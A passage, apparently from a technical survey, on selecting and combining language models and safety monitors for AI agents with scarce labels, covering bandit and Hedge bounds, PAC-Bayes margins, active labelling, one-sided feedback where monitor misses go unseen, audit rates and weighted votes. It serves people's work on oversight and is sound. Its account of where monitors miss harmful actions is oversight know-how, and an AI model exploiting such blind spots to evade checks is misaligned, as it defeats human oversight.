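In each round, the wrong prior changes the choice with probability at most 2ε, so over T rounds it changes the course of events with probability at most 2Tε. A changed course can lose at most T, so the expected loss is at most 2T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and ten rounds, this is 2 out of a possible 10. Beyond 50 rounds, the bound exceeds the total reward available and is uninformative. If each of the four models is equally likely to be best, and the team's weights are its beliefs about which one is, ε is 0.35 and the bound is already uninformative at two rounds.

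The T² is unavoidable in the worst case, where there are many more candidates than rounds. So the result suits short runs with a nearly correct prior, such as when a website has a few chances to recommend an article before a reader leaves. In one simulation with six candidates and ten rounds, Simchowitz and colleagues learned the prior from earlier runs. Thompson sampling came close to its performance with the true prior when they learned both the candidates' average rewards and how those rewards were correlated, but fell well short when they learned only the averages. Correlations help because a result for one candidate also gives the team information about others it did not use.

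Another way to use such information is to fill in the results the team never saw. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, train a model to predict outcomes one after another from earlier outcomes and text, such as an article's headline. Their version of Thompson sampling generates the missing outcomes and chooses an action based on the completed record. A fair coin and a coin with two identical but unknown faces have the same odds on the first toss, but one toss of the second coin reveals the result of every later toss. Methods that generate only the next outcome cannot distinguish a candidate worth testing from one that is merely unpredictable, and their regret can grow in proportion to T.

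### Selecting among learners and language models

The candidates so far have had fixed error rates. Some candidates improve with use, such as a system that tunes itself to the team's tasks. When such a candidate is rarely chosen, it improves less and is also harder to judge. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) studies this problem for candidates that are themselves bandit algorithms, which the paper calls base learners.

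The method keeps one set of beliefs about the rewards of all actions and updates it with every result, whichever learner produced it. Each round, it draws one possible set of average rewards from these beliefs. For each learner, it adds up how far that learner's past actions fell short of the best action under the draw, and it picks the learner with the smallest total. A learner that has rarely been used has a low total, so the method picks it again. If one learner falls short by 0.05 per use and another by 0.25, the method uses the second about a fifth as often.

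With M learners, the regret is at most of order d*M√T + √(MT), up to logarithmic factors, where d* measures how quickly the best learner's own regret grows. The bound applies to regret averaged over situations drawn from the prior, and the proof assumes that the prior is correct. It therefore doesn't cover the case that a team unsure of its prior needs to guard against, where the prior is wrong.

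Afshar and colleagues also tested wrong priors, in simulations with two actions, four Thompson samplers as base learners and 5,000 rounds. The selecting method started with the wrong belief about which action was better, off by four of its own standard deviations. It recovered when one of the four learners had the right prior, but was no longer competitive when none did. Letting all the learners see every result improved performance in each setup they compared. So a team may be able to correct a bad starting belief by including one candidate that rests on different assumptions, though the evidence comes from one small, simple problem.

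*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) addresses the choice of which language model to adopt for a particular use. Its system, CUPID, shows a user two models' responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. From the answers it estimates how useful each model is to this user and how uncertain each estimate is. It favours models whose estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty is high, so a model it has hardly tried can still be shown. It also treats similar models as likely to suit the same user, so each comparison can inform the estimates for models that were not part of it.

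All models start with equal estimates. The user can add a hint such as "I need a cheap model", and a separate language model then picks the candidates that fit. These candidates get a capped bonus, so the hint steers the search without outweighing the comparisons. A second adjustment penalises expensive models when spending runs ahead of the budget.

In tests with 25 OpenAI models and simulated users, CUPID found a model that met the user's aims in all 20 runs. A method based on the LMArena leaderboard succeeded in 20 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the type of user. ε-greedy, which usually picks the current favourite and occasionally a random model, succeeded in 80 to 100 percent. Each type of user had only five runs, so the difference between 80 and 100 percent is one run. The simulated user was a language model with access to the models' specifications, which real users may not read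 or understand.

Nguyen and colleagues gave CUPID adversarial, unchanging or gibberish hints as it searched 37 models for the best at competition mathematics. The models it chose still scored about 79 out of 100 on average, compared with 72 for ε-greedy and 59 for the LMArena method. In a study with 51 people, CUPID chose cheaper models than the LMArena method, which ignores cost, and participants rated the quality of its choices as comparable or better. Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of the prior to future work, so these results do not show how well CUPID would perform if its prior were confident but wrong about particular models.

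### Parallel runs and forced exploration

The most reliable remedy for a poor prior is to score every candidate, which turns bandit feedback into full feedback. The team can let all four models write code for the same task, use only A's version and have the reviewer score all four. D then builds up a record without any of its errors reaching users. This takes three extra runs and three extra reviews per task, so a team with few labels may do it only for a random sample of tasks. Full feedback is usually easier to get for monitors, because one label is enough to score them all.

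Suppose the team already knows that A errs on 8 percent of tasks. If D's true error rate is 4 percent, a sample of about 100 scored tasks makes the difference equal to two standard errors. At a sampling rate of 10 percent, collecting that sample takes about 1,000 tasks.

Parallel runs are harder for agents that send messages, spend money or hold long conversations. A second agent can work in a sandbox, but its score then depends on how well the sandbox imitates the real setting. If the team cannot build a good sandbox, it has to use the distrusted model on some real tasks to score it.

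The team can force such use by drawing a model uniformly at random on a fixed fraction of tasks. With a fraction of 5 percent, no model's share falls below 1.25 percent, and the largest possible estimated loss in EXP3 is 80. Once the team has found D, this exploration adds about 1.5 errors per 1,000 tasks. But a share of 1.25 percent gives D only 12 or 13 uses per 1,000 tasks, so the 100 uses would take almost 8,000 tasks. A team that wants to know whether D is better should reserve about 10 percent of tasks for it until the 100 results are in. If D errs on 20 percent of tasks, it makes 12 more errors during the trial than A would have made. If D errs on 4 percent, switching to it avoids 12 errors within 300 tasks.

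The team should pick the trial tasks at random and record the probability with which it chose each model. If it gives D only easy or low-stakes work, the team will learn little about how D would do on the rest.

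## Choosing a model with few labels

So far a reviewer has labelled every action, or at least the result of every task, but many teams have only a few hundred labelled items when they must commit to one model or monitor. Suppose the team has 500 labelled past actions. It runs monitors A, B, C and D on all of them, then chooses one to use from that point on.

### One choice from a fixed test set

The team wants the monitor with the lowest true error rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited supply of similar actions. By luck, the observed rate on 500 actions can be higher or lower. For one monitor picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a flattering result. If the n test items are independent draws from the supply, then for any margin t,

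P(true error ≥ observed error + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With four monitors there are four chances of a flattering result, and picking the one that looks best favours the lucky. The team therefore sets a total risk δ of being wrong about any of them and allots monitor i the part πᵢ · δ. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes this weighting as a general way to turn a bound for one candidate into a bound for all of them. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to πᵢ · δ and solving for t gives the margin for monitor i:

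tᵢ = √((ln(1/πᵢ) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

By the union bound, the chance that at least one margin fails is at most the sum of the separate risks, which is δ because the prior weights sum to 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every monitor's true error is at most its observed error plus its own margin. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) states the result for any bounded loss, with the margin multiplied by the width of the loss's range. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) shows that unequal weights also keep the bound useful for infinitely many candidates, which a common margin cannot do.

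The table assumes that the observed error rates match those in the team's earlier record. It uses δ = 0.05 and gives every figure in percent. The last column uses a sharper formula, explained below.

| Monitor | Observed error | Margin, 500 items | Limit on true error, 500 items | Limit on true error, 2,000 items | Sharper limit, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (prior 0.60) | 8.0 | 5.9 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
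| B (prior 0.25) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| C (prior 0.14) | 10.0 | 7.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| D (prior 0.01) | 4.0 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

If the team picks the monitor with the lowest limit, D has to beat A by 2.8 points, or 14 errors in 500 items, and B by 11 errors. D made only 10 fewer errors than B, so the team would pick B. With 2,000 items, the margins for A and D shrink to 3.0 and 4.4 points, so the lead D needs over A halves to 1.4 points, or 28 errors.

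That outcome owes more to Hoeffding's inequality than to the evidence. The inequality allows for error rates near 50 percent, where luck has the largest effect, and is loose for monitors that err rarely. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* gives a version, credited to Langford, that takes the observed rate into account:

kl(observed error, true error) ≤ (ln(1/πᵢ) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

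where kl(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). On 500 items this lowers D's limit from 12.7 to 8.4 percent, about what Hoeffding's inequality gives with four times as many labels. D then has the lowest limit of the four. A calculation from exact binomial probabilities is tighter still, so it makes sense to try a better formula before paying for more labels.

To show that D is better than A, D's upper limit must lie below A's lower limit, so having the lowest upper limit isn't enough. With Hoeffding margins in both directions, D would need a lead of 15.6 points on 500 items, which is impossible when A errs on only 8 percent. An observed lead of 4 points would require about 7,600 items.

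The guarantee holds only if the team fixes the weights before it sees the test results, so it can't raise D's weight after noticing D's low error count. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) notes that the "prior" in this bound (here, the weights) need not have anything to do with prior beliefs. A team could give D more weight because D is cheap and a tight margin for it would be useful. With equal weights, every margin is 6.6 points, which is 0.7 points wider for A and 2.1 points narrower for D.

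Every variant the team tries also needs a share of the prior weight. If the team tests 100 versions of D's prompt and divides D's 1 percent equally among them, the margin for each version is 11.0 points instead of 8.7. If the versions give nearly the same verdicts, testing all of them is only slightly more likely to produce a lucky result than testing one. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* calls the union bound quite crude in such cases. The regret bound for exponential weights penalizes near-copies less, because their prior weights add up.

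Seldin applies the bound to decision trees, which classify an item by the answers to yes-or-no questions about it. A set of d fixed questions has 2^d combinations of answers, so there are 2^(2^d) ways to assign one of two outcomes to each combination. The same count applies to rules that send each action to either A or D. With equal weights and 500 items, three questions give 256 rules and a margin of 9.2 points, while five questions give over four billion rules and a margin of 15.9 points. Seldin notes that giving some trees more weight tightens the bound if the knowledge behind the choice is right and may loosen it if that knowledge is wrong.

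PAC-Bayes extends the bound to a team that draws a monitor at random with weights u. It replaces ln(1/πᵢ) with KL(u‖π), the same divergence as in the regret bound. But even when u puts all its weight on one monitor, the version in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* adds ln(2√n). For 500 items, that is 3.8 on top of D's ln(1/πᵢ) + ln(1/δ) of 7.6, so a team that will use a single monitor is better off without the extension.

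### Comparing monitors item by item

Separate margins for A and D ignore the fact that both monitors judged the same actions. Suppose both err on 12 of the 500 actions, A alone errs on 28 and D alone on 8. The 12 shared errors, and the 452 actions that both got right, say nothing about which monitor is better. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two losses on each action and computes

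standard error = √(variance of the differences / n).

Here the standard error is 1.2 points. Treating the two error rates as unrelated would give 1.5 points, and the team would need about 800 actions to bring that down to 1.2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance, which arises because language models tend to find the same questions hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses the paired variance as the sum of the two separate variances minus twice their covariance. If two models had perfectly correlated scores, the paired variance could fall to zero. If their errors tend to fall on different items, the covariance can be negative, and the paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one.

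Pairing the losses doesn't help with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the numbers. A difference between two losses runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single loss, so D's margin would double to 17.4 points. It is better to count the actions on which exactly one of the two monitors was wrong. There were 36, and D was right on 28 of them. If A and D were equally good, each of these actions would be like a fair coin toss, and D would be right on 28 or more with probability 0.0006.

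The team can use the prior here too. With A as the established monitor, it needs to test only the three challengers against A, and it can divide δ among them in proportion to their prior weights. D gets 0.01/0.40 of 0.05, or 0.00125. D's p-value of 0.0006 is smaller, so the team can conclude that D is better than A from 500 actions, where separate Hoeffding margins would need thousands. With equal shares of δ, 25 wins out of 36 would have been enough, a lead of 14, but D's low prior raises the required lead to 20.

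The exact count also avoids relying on the normal approximation, which is disputed for small samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* considers this approximation, the basis of most confidence intervals, usable above about 100 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that it fails below a few hundred, including in paired comparisons, and recommends a paired Bayesian method. The second, more cautious view seems wiser for a team with 500 actions, only 36 of which separate the monitors.

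All these calculations treat the 500 actions as independent. If they come from 50 sessions of ten actions each, a confusing session may trip the same monitor several times. If the differences within a session have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard error rises from 1.2 to 2.0 points. D's lead of 4 points is then two standard errors instead of more than three. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares two corrections. One calculates the variance directly from the grouped differences, and the other fits a model with a random effect for each group. The direct calculation still estimates the right variance when the correlation is stronger in some groups than in others, while the fitted model averages over that variation.

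Adding items to a test set reduces only sampling error. If the labels were wrong, the test set would favour the wrong monitor however many items it had.

### A label budget for a stream

Now suppose the team has no test set. The agent will take 10,000 actions, all four monitors will judge each one, and the reviewer has time to label 1,000. In the simplest scheme, the team labels each action with probability q = 0.1. When it labels an action, it divides every monitor's loss by q and applies the Hedge update. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. Dividing by q is the same correction that EXP3 makes for models the team rarely uses.

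For right-or-wrong losses, the inequality that suits candidates with few errors now gives

M − L(i) ≤ ln(1/πᵢ)/η + (η/(2q)) · M,

where M is again the team's expected total of errors. The next table gives the resulting limits on regret against D if D errs on 4 percent of the actions and the team uses the best η for each case.

| Labels in 10,000 actions | Limit if D's prior weight is 0.01 | Limit if D's prior weight is 0.25 |
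|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 243 | 120 |
| 100 | 1,222 | 499 |

Using A throughout would cause a regret of 400. Both guarantees are below that with 1,000 labels, but neither is with 100. A poor prior also raises the limit more when labels are scarce, by 123 errors with a tenth of the labels compared with 30 with full labelling.

The timing of the review also matters, because a label given before the action goes through also prevents an error. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies this setting for K equally trusted candidates and k labels. Its limit on regret is twice the smaller of T√(2 ln K / k) and T² ln K / k². With the team's 1,000 labels, the second term is smaller and gives a limit of 277. The first term, which has the form of the usual guarantee for labels that arrive after the action, would give 1,053. Neither calculation uses the fact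 that the monitors rarely err.

Labelling actions at random wastes most of the labels. When all four monitors give the same verdict, they have the same loss, so the label doesn't change any monitor's share of the weight. At the error rates in the example, the monitors can disagree on at most 2,800 of the 10,000 actions. Labelling only the actions they disagree on would give exactly the same shares and regret as labelling all 10,000. The other labels would show only how often all four monitors are wrong together.

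Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020) built a method called Model Picker on this idea in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*. It uses exponential weights and requests a label with a probability that depends on how strongly the classifiers disagree under the current weights. For yes-or-no verdicts, the measure of disagreement is s(1 − s), where s is the share of the total weight held by classifiers that output yes. It is 0.25 for an even split and zero when all agree.

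With k classifiers, the regret of Model Picker is at most 2√(2T ln k), four times the standard Hedge bound with every label. The bound does not include a label budget because the number of labels Model Picker requests depends on how much the classifiers disagree. In experiments, it needed up to 2.6 times fewer labels than competing methods. On random streams, the difficulty of finding the best classifier depends on the squared gap in accuracy divided by the rate of disagreement. Likewise, in the paired comparison above, a gap of 4 points was easier to establish because A and D disagreed on only 7.2 percent of actions.

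*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds. A forecaster that chose which labels to see had slightly higher regret than one that saw them all, but used far fewer labels. In one of the two settings, the theoretical rates imply that cutting regret per round by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as many labels if the forecaster sees every label, but ten times as many if it chooses them.

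### Online LLM Picker

Model Picker needs a fixed list of possible labels, which open-ended questions don't have. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models that write free text. Its method, Online LLM Picker, scores an answer by its similarity to an annotator's reference answer. The similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping sequences of words, or BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the text. The loss is one minus the similarity.

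For each prompt, the method

1. collects an answer from every model;
2. treats each answer in turn as if it were the reference, computes the losses the models would then have, and takes the variance of those losses under the current weights;
3. multiplies the largest of these variances by the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled to be 1 for equal weights and 0 when one model has everything;
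4. asks for the reference with a probability equal to this product, or to the learning rate if that is higher;
5. divides the losses by that probability and updates the weights, if it asked.

If two of three equally weighted models give the same answer and the third gives a completely different one, the variance and the product are both 0.22. The method never requests a label when all the answers are identical.

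The learning rate takes its idea from AdaHedge, which lowers η according to the losses so far:

ηₜ = √(ln m / (t · (V̂ₜ + ε))),

where m is the number of models, V̂ₜ is a moving average of the variance of the losses on labelled prompts, and ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. The moving average gives recent labels more influence and smooths out the effect of a few noisy ones. Using η as a minimum probability serves a different purpose. Without it, the method could divide a loss by a tiny number, or become confident early and stop asking.

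Turrin and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets covering question answering, arithmetic, calculus, grammar correction, conversation, medicine and finance. Each pool had 5 to 54 models, with more than 130 in all, and each stream had 78 to 5,000 prompts. They ran 500 random streams for each dataset and label budget. They compared the method with four others: random labelling, labelling at a fixed rate when models disagree, and two rules based on other measures of uncertainty.

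Online LLM Picker saved the most labels on SQuAD v2, a question set in which some questions have no answer in the given text. It found the best model in every run after labelling 17 percent of the stream, while the best competitor needed 60 percent, so it used 71.67 percent fewer labels. It reduced regret the most on the arithmetic problems with a budget of 120 labels, from 9.22 for random labelling to 3.67, a factor of 2.51. Averaged over the 700 prompts in the stream, that difference is less than one point of similarity per prompt.

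These results are the best cases, but on grammar correction regret fell by only 1 percent. On five of the ten datasets, the method had to label more than 70 percent of the stream before it found the best model in every run. That is a large share, though the competing methods needed even more labels.

A team may also accept a model that is nearly the best. Turrin and colleagues counted the labels needed to come within 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent of the best score in every run. Compared with the best competitor, their method needed fewer labels in 33 of the 40 combinations of dataset and tolerance, the same number in five and more in two. Those two were both at the 2.5 percent tolerance, where the method needed 28 percent more labels on calculus and 20 percent more on the SQuAD question set. At that tolerance it saved labels on only half the datasets. The method is most useful when a team needs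 to distinguish between models with similar scores.

Deployment would be harder than the experiments. Turrin and colleagues scaled each method's probability of asking for a label until it used the intended number on average, but a team has to guess that scale before the stream arrives. They knew when a method had found the best model because they had all the references. They drew the prompts at random from a fixed set, so the models' expected relative performance didn't change over time. They give no regret bound for the method.

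Every model also has to answer every prompt. Comparing the answers from 54 models takes only about 0.16 seconds per prompt on a laptop, but running the models may take a lot of compute. The similarity measure can also fail. On medical text, several measures that Turrin and colleagues tried gave nearly constant scores, which left the methods little better than random.

### Where an unequal prior would enter

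Turrin and colleagues start all models with equal weights and did not test any other prior. An unequal prior would change the method in several places. The simplest change is that the weight of model i would be multiplied by πᵢ, as in the basic rule.

The ln m in the learning rate equals ln(1/πᵢ) when all m models are trusted equally. Under the team's prior, ln(1/πᵢ) differs between monitors, so the team would have to choose one value to use in the learning rate, as it does for plain Hedge.

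The prior would also influence which actions the team labels. Suppose only D flags an action. With equal weights, the disagreement is 0.25 · 0.75, or 0.19, and the team asks for a label on about one such action in five. With the team's prior, the disagreement is 0.01 · 0.99, and the scaled entropy of the weights is 0.70. Their product is 0.007, so the team asks for a label on about one such action in 144. These labels could show that D is right, so a low prior on D would slow its own correction, much as it does under bandit feedback.

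The minimum probability of asking limits the damage. If the average variance is 0.2, the minimum is about 8 percent after 1,000 actions and 3 percent after 10,000. The team could also use equal weights to decide when to ask and prior-based weights to choose a monitor. In either case, dividing each loss by the probability of asking keeps the estimates right on average.

### When only a handful of labels is possible

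*Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) studies even smaller budgets. Vineyard managers need to know how much cold their vines can stand, but can usually afford only two to five measurements per season. The candidates are 17 models trained on other grape varieties. Hedge initially gives them equal weights and averages their predictions.

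With so few labels, the hard decision is whether to measure today or wait for a day when the models disagree more. Goebel and colleagues divide the season into as many segments as there are labels and take one measurement in each. Under an older approach, the secretary rule, the first 37 percent or so of a segment is for observation only, and the measurement falls on the first later day when the models disagree more than on any earlier day in the segment. If the strongest disagreement came during the observation period, the measurement falls on the segment's last day, which may be a poor choice.

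The "episodic prior" in the title is a set of weather records from past seasons. Running the models on these records requires no labels and shows how much the models tend to disagree at each time of year. One method sets a threshold at 63 percent of the average past maximum disagreement and lowers it to zero by the end of the segment. Another uses the fixed threshold that would have worked best in past seasons.

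In a crop simulator, both methods beat evenly spaced measurements. For soil nitrogen under sorghum, the average error was 2.95 with no labels, 2.37 with two evenly spaced labels and 1.45 with two labels chosen by the falling bar. The gains were small on real grape data, where the average error was 1.58 with no labels and 1.49 with five well-timed ones. Two evenly spaced labels raised the error to 1.64, so a few badly timed labels can be worse than none.

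This prior guides when to ask for a label rather than which candidate to trust. A team could build one by running its monitors on old agent logs and recording where the monitors disagree. It could still start Hedge from its own weights, but with only a handful of labels, those starting weights would largely determine the outcome. Even if A errs on five labelled actions and D gets all five right, D's weight relative to A's grows by a factor of only 1.7 at η = 0.105. At η = 1, the value Goebel and colleagues use, it grows by a factor of 148, which would raise D from 1/60 of A's weight to about 2.5 times A's.

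### Choosing a model for each prompt

A single model may not be best for every item. When a judge compared answers from six language models to prompts from the Nectar dataset, no model won more than 32 percent of the time. In *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022) chose a classifier for each item based on the item's features. On CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, their method matched the accuracy of the strongest competitor using less than a tenth as many labels.

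*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language models. It describes each prompt by d numbers and estimates each model's quality as a weighted sum of them. All models start from the same estimate, so a team that trusts one model more than the others would have to change that model's starting estimate. At regular intervals, the method requests feedback on whichever earlier prompt would most reduce the uncertainty in its estimates. If it could request feedback only on the current prompt, an adversary could submit unusual prompts whenever feedback was due, and the team would learn nothing about how the models perform on other prompts.

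If the judge scores all K models on each of m chosen prompts, regret is at most of order dT/√m, up to a logarithmic factor. If the judge scores only the model that answered, the bound grows by a factor of √K. Regret here compares the team with the best model for each prompt, a stricter standard than the best single model. These bounds, too, describe only how regret scales. With 40 numbers per prompt (d = 40), for example, dT/√m exceeds the number of prompts, T, until m passes 1,600.

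The next table gives the measured regret on Nectar over 60,000 prompts, averaged over five runs. "Current prompt only" is a simpler method that can't ask about earlier prompts.

| Prompts with feedback | All six scored, any earlier prompt | All six scored, current prompt only | One scored, any earlier prompt | One scored, current prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
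| 2,000 | 441 | 408 | 3,084 | 3,580 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 129 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back barely helped when the judge scored all six models. With 1,000 or 2,000 prompts it did slightly worse, though by little more than the variation between runs. When the judge scored only the model that answered, looking back reduced regret by 5 percent with 1,000 prompts and by 28 percent with 10,000.

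Scoring all six models reduced regret much more, even after accounting for the extra judgements. Scoring all six on 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 judgements, and regret was then 673 or less. When only the models that answered were scored, regret was still above 1,500 after 20,000 judgements.

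## Combining monitors

Monitors are harder to weight and combine than most candidates because harmful actions are rare, a miss usually does far more damage than a false alarm, and nobody learns of a miss unless someone checks an action the monitor let through.

### Rare harm and unequal costs

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Each miss adds 100 to the loss and each false alarm adds 1. Monitor D misses 2 of the harmful actions and raises 50 false alarms, for a total loss of 250. A rule that never flags anything has a loss of 1,000 but makes only 10 errors, compared with D's 52. A team that counted all errors equally would conclude that it needs no monitor.

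The standard bound is too loose to help. A single loss can now be as high as 100, so with four equally trusted monitors and the best learning rate, the Hoeffding bound limits regret to

100 · √(½ · 10,000 · ln 4) = 8,326.

That is more than eight times the loss from never flagging. The proof allows for a loss of 100 in every round, although only 10 rounds can have a loss that large.

Seldin's version of the bound grows with the costs the team actually incurs. If no single loss exceeds B, the horizon term becomes (ηB/2) · M, where M is the team's expected total cost. With the best η, regret against a monitor with total cost L and prior weight π is at most

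Bk + √(B²k² + 2BkL), where k = ln(1/π).

For L = 250 and π = 0.25, the limit is 436, so the team's expected cost is at most 686, which is below 1,000. This assumes that the team knew the figure of 250 in advance and used it to set η to 0.0064 per unit of cost. If the team had instead tuned η for a best cost of 1,000, the limit would be 492, which is only slightly higher. A poor prior raises the limit more. With η tuned for each case, the limit is 219 if the best monitor started with 60 percent of the weight, and 1,126 if it started with 1 percent. In the second case, never flagging has the better guarantee.

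The rarity of harmful actions also makes a flag less reliable. Only 8 of D's 58 flags are right, or 14 percent, whereas 99 percent would be right on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the common F1 score because it depends on how frequent harm is. The paper instead reports the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 percent of harmless ones. For this team, a false alarm rate of 10 percent would still be far too high, because it would cost 999, about the same as missing every harmful action.

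If a monitor outputs a probability p that an action is harmful, the expected loss is 100p for letting the action through and 1 − p for flagging it. The team should therefore flag whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent, provided p matches how often such actions are harmful.

### Misses that nobody sees

These limits assume that the team learns the right label for every action. More often, a reviewer looks only at flagged actions, so the team finds out about its false alarms but not its misses. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced this kind of feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with a learner who judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether one is good only by tasting it. Under bandit feedback, the team always sees the loss of the candidate it used, but here it sees no loss when it doesn't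 flag an action.

Which errors stay hidden depends on the application. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter whose users often never check the emails it removes, so false alarms stay hidden.

One-sided feedback does little harm if one of the four monitors never errs. The team can flag an action whenever any monitor that has not yet raised a false alarm flags it. The perfect monitor flags every harmful action, so the team misses nothing. Each false alarm eliminates at least one monitor, so the team raises at most three false alarms. Raman and colleagues show that if a finite pool contains a perfect candidate, the number of mistakes need not grow with the horizon T. For some infinite pools, it must grow like √T or even like T.

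They prove that when no monitor is perfect, the best achievable regret lies between √(dT/8) and 3√(dT · ln T). Here d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback and a perfect candidate. For four monitors, d is at most 2. With d = 2 and T = 10,000, the bounds are 50 and about 1,290 mistakes, whereas never flagging would result in 10. So the theory shows that learning is possible but gives this team no useful guarantee.

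The usual remedy is to audit some unflagged actions at random. Suppose a rule makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses when it sees every label. The team runs this rule, audits each unflagged action with probability q and corrects the rule only when it finds a mistake. On average it finds one miss in every 1/q, so it expects at most M₋/q misses. It also checks at most qT harmless actions. If each of these checks counts as a mistake, the best q is √(M₋/T), and the total is at most

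M₊ + 2√(T · M₋).

Raman and colleagues credit this bound to Helmbold and colleagues. Chase and Mehalel later showed in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) that when a perfect candidate exists, a deterministic learner can succeed whenever a randomised one can.

If a miss costs 100, an audit costs 1 and M₋ = 2, the best q is 14 percent. Audits and misses together could then cost up to 2,828. That limit includes about 14 misses, although only 10 actions are harmful.

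Rare harm makes random audits weak in practice as well. If the team uses D, 2 of the 9,942 unflagged actions are misses. Auditing 1 percent of these actions means about 99 checks and a 2 percent chance of finding either miss. The team would have to check about 7,700 actions for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding a miss also causes a problem, because the usual correction divides the loss of 100 by the 1 percent chance of an audit. The resulting loss estimate of 10,000 would remove practically all of D's weight at η = 0.0064, even if D is the best monitor.

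A better plan is to run all four monitors on every action and review every action that any of them flags. If each monitor flags about 60 actions, that takes at most about 240 reviews. The weights are the same as they would be with 10,000 labels, because labels don't affect the weights where all four monitors agree.

The team still doesn't learn about harmful actions that all four monitors miss. A random sample of the remaining actions can detect these only if they are fairly common. If 300 checks find nothing, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of those actions are harmful, but that could still mean almost 100 misses. The team can improve its chances by checking more often where it expects harmful actions, such as among those with scores just below the alarm level. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) takes a similar approach, adapting an algorithm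 by Helmbold and colleagues to a language task. It runs separate audits for each kind of action, because some kinds are much more common than others, and checks more often when the imbalance is large.

### Weighted votes

Once the team has verdicts from several monitors on an action, it can follow one monitor or take a vote among them. In a simple example, harmful and harmless actions are equally common, and missing a harmful action is as bad as flagging a harmless one. Three monitors each err on 20 percent of actions, and a fourth errs on 5 percent.

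If errors are independent, a verdict from a monitor with error rate e multiplies the odds in favour of that verdict by (1 − e)/e. Logarithms turn these products into sums, so the best weight for each vote is

ln((1 − e)/e).

The weight is 1.39 for each of the three weaker monitors and 2.94 for the strong one. Together, the weaker monitors have a weight of 4.16, so they can outvote the strong one when they all disagree with it. They should, because the odds are then 64 to 19 that they are right.

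The argument fails if the three monitors share their errors. If they always give the same verdict, their agreement is worth a single vote of 1.39, but the rule counts it three times. The next table also includes a middle case, in which the three vote as one monitor on 20 percent of actions and err independently on the rest, so the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2. The strong monitor errs independently of the three in every case.

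| Errors (%) | Independent | Correlation 0.2 | Three identical monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strong monitor | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Draw one of the four with equal probability | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Equal votes, ties broken by a coin toss | 6.8 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| Votes weighted by ln((1 − e)/e) | 3.2 | 6.6 | 20.0 |

The weighted vote beats the strong monitor only while the correlation is below about 0.11. Drawing a monitor has the same expected error in every column because that error depends only on the monitors' individual error rates. Hedge would move the weight towards the strong monitor, which has a 5 percent error rate, but it would never reach 3.2 percent by drawing, however long it ran.

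When harm is rare, each monitor should have separate error rates for harmful and harmless actions. D is 160 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one, so a flag from D adds ln(160), or 5.1, to the total evidence for harm. If D doesn't flag, the total falls by only 1.6, because D misses a fifth of harmful actions. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful and missing one is 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless action, the team should flag when the total exceeds ln(999) − ln(100), or 2.3.

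Suppose the team has four monitors that are each as good as D. A single flag gives a total of 0.3, which is too low, and two flags give 6.9. The next table shows the expected cost of each possible rule. In the last column, all four vote as one monitor on 40 percent of actions.

| Flags needed for an alarm | Cost if errors are independent | Cost if the correlation is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 220 |
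| 2 | 29 | 117 |
| 3 | 181 | 208 |
| 4 | 590 | 454 |

Using one monitor alone costs 250. Requiring two flags has the lowest cost in both columns, but the correlation makes that cost four times as high. A strict majority, which needs three flags, misses too much.

### Learning the vote weights

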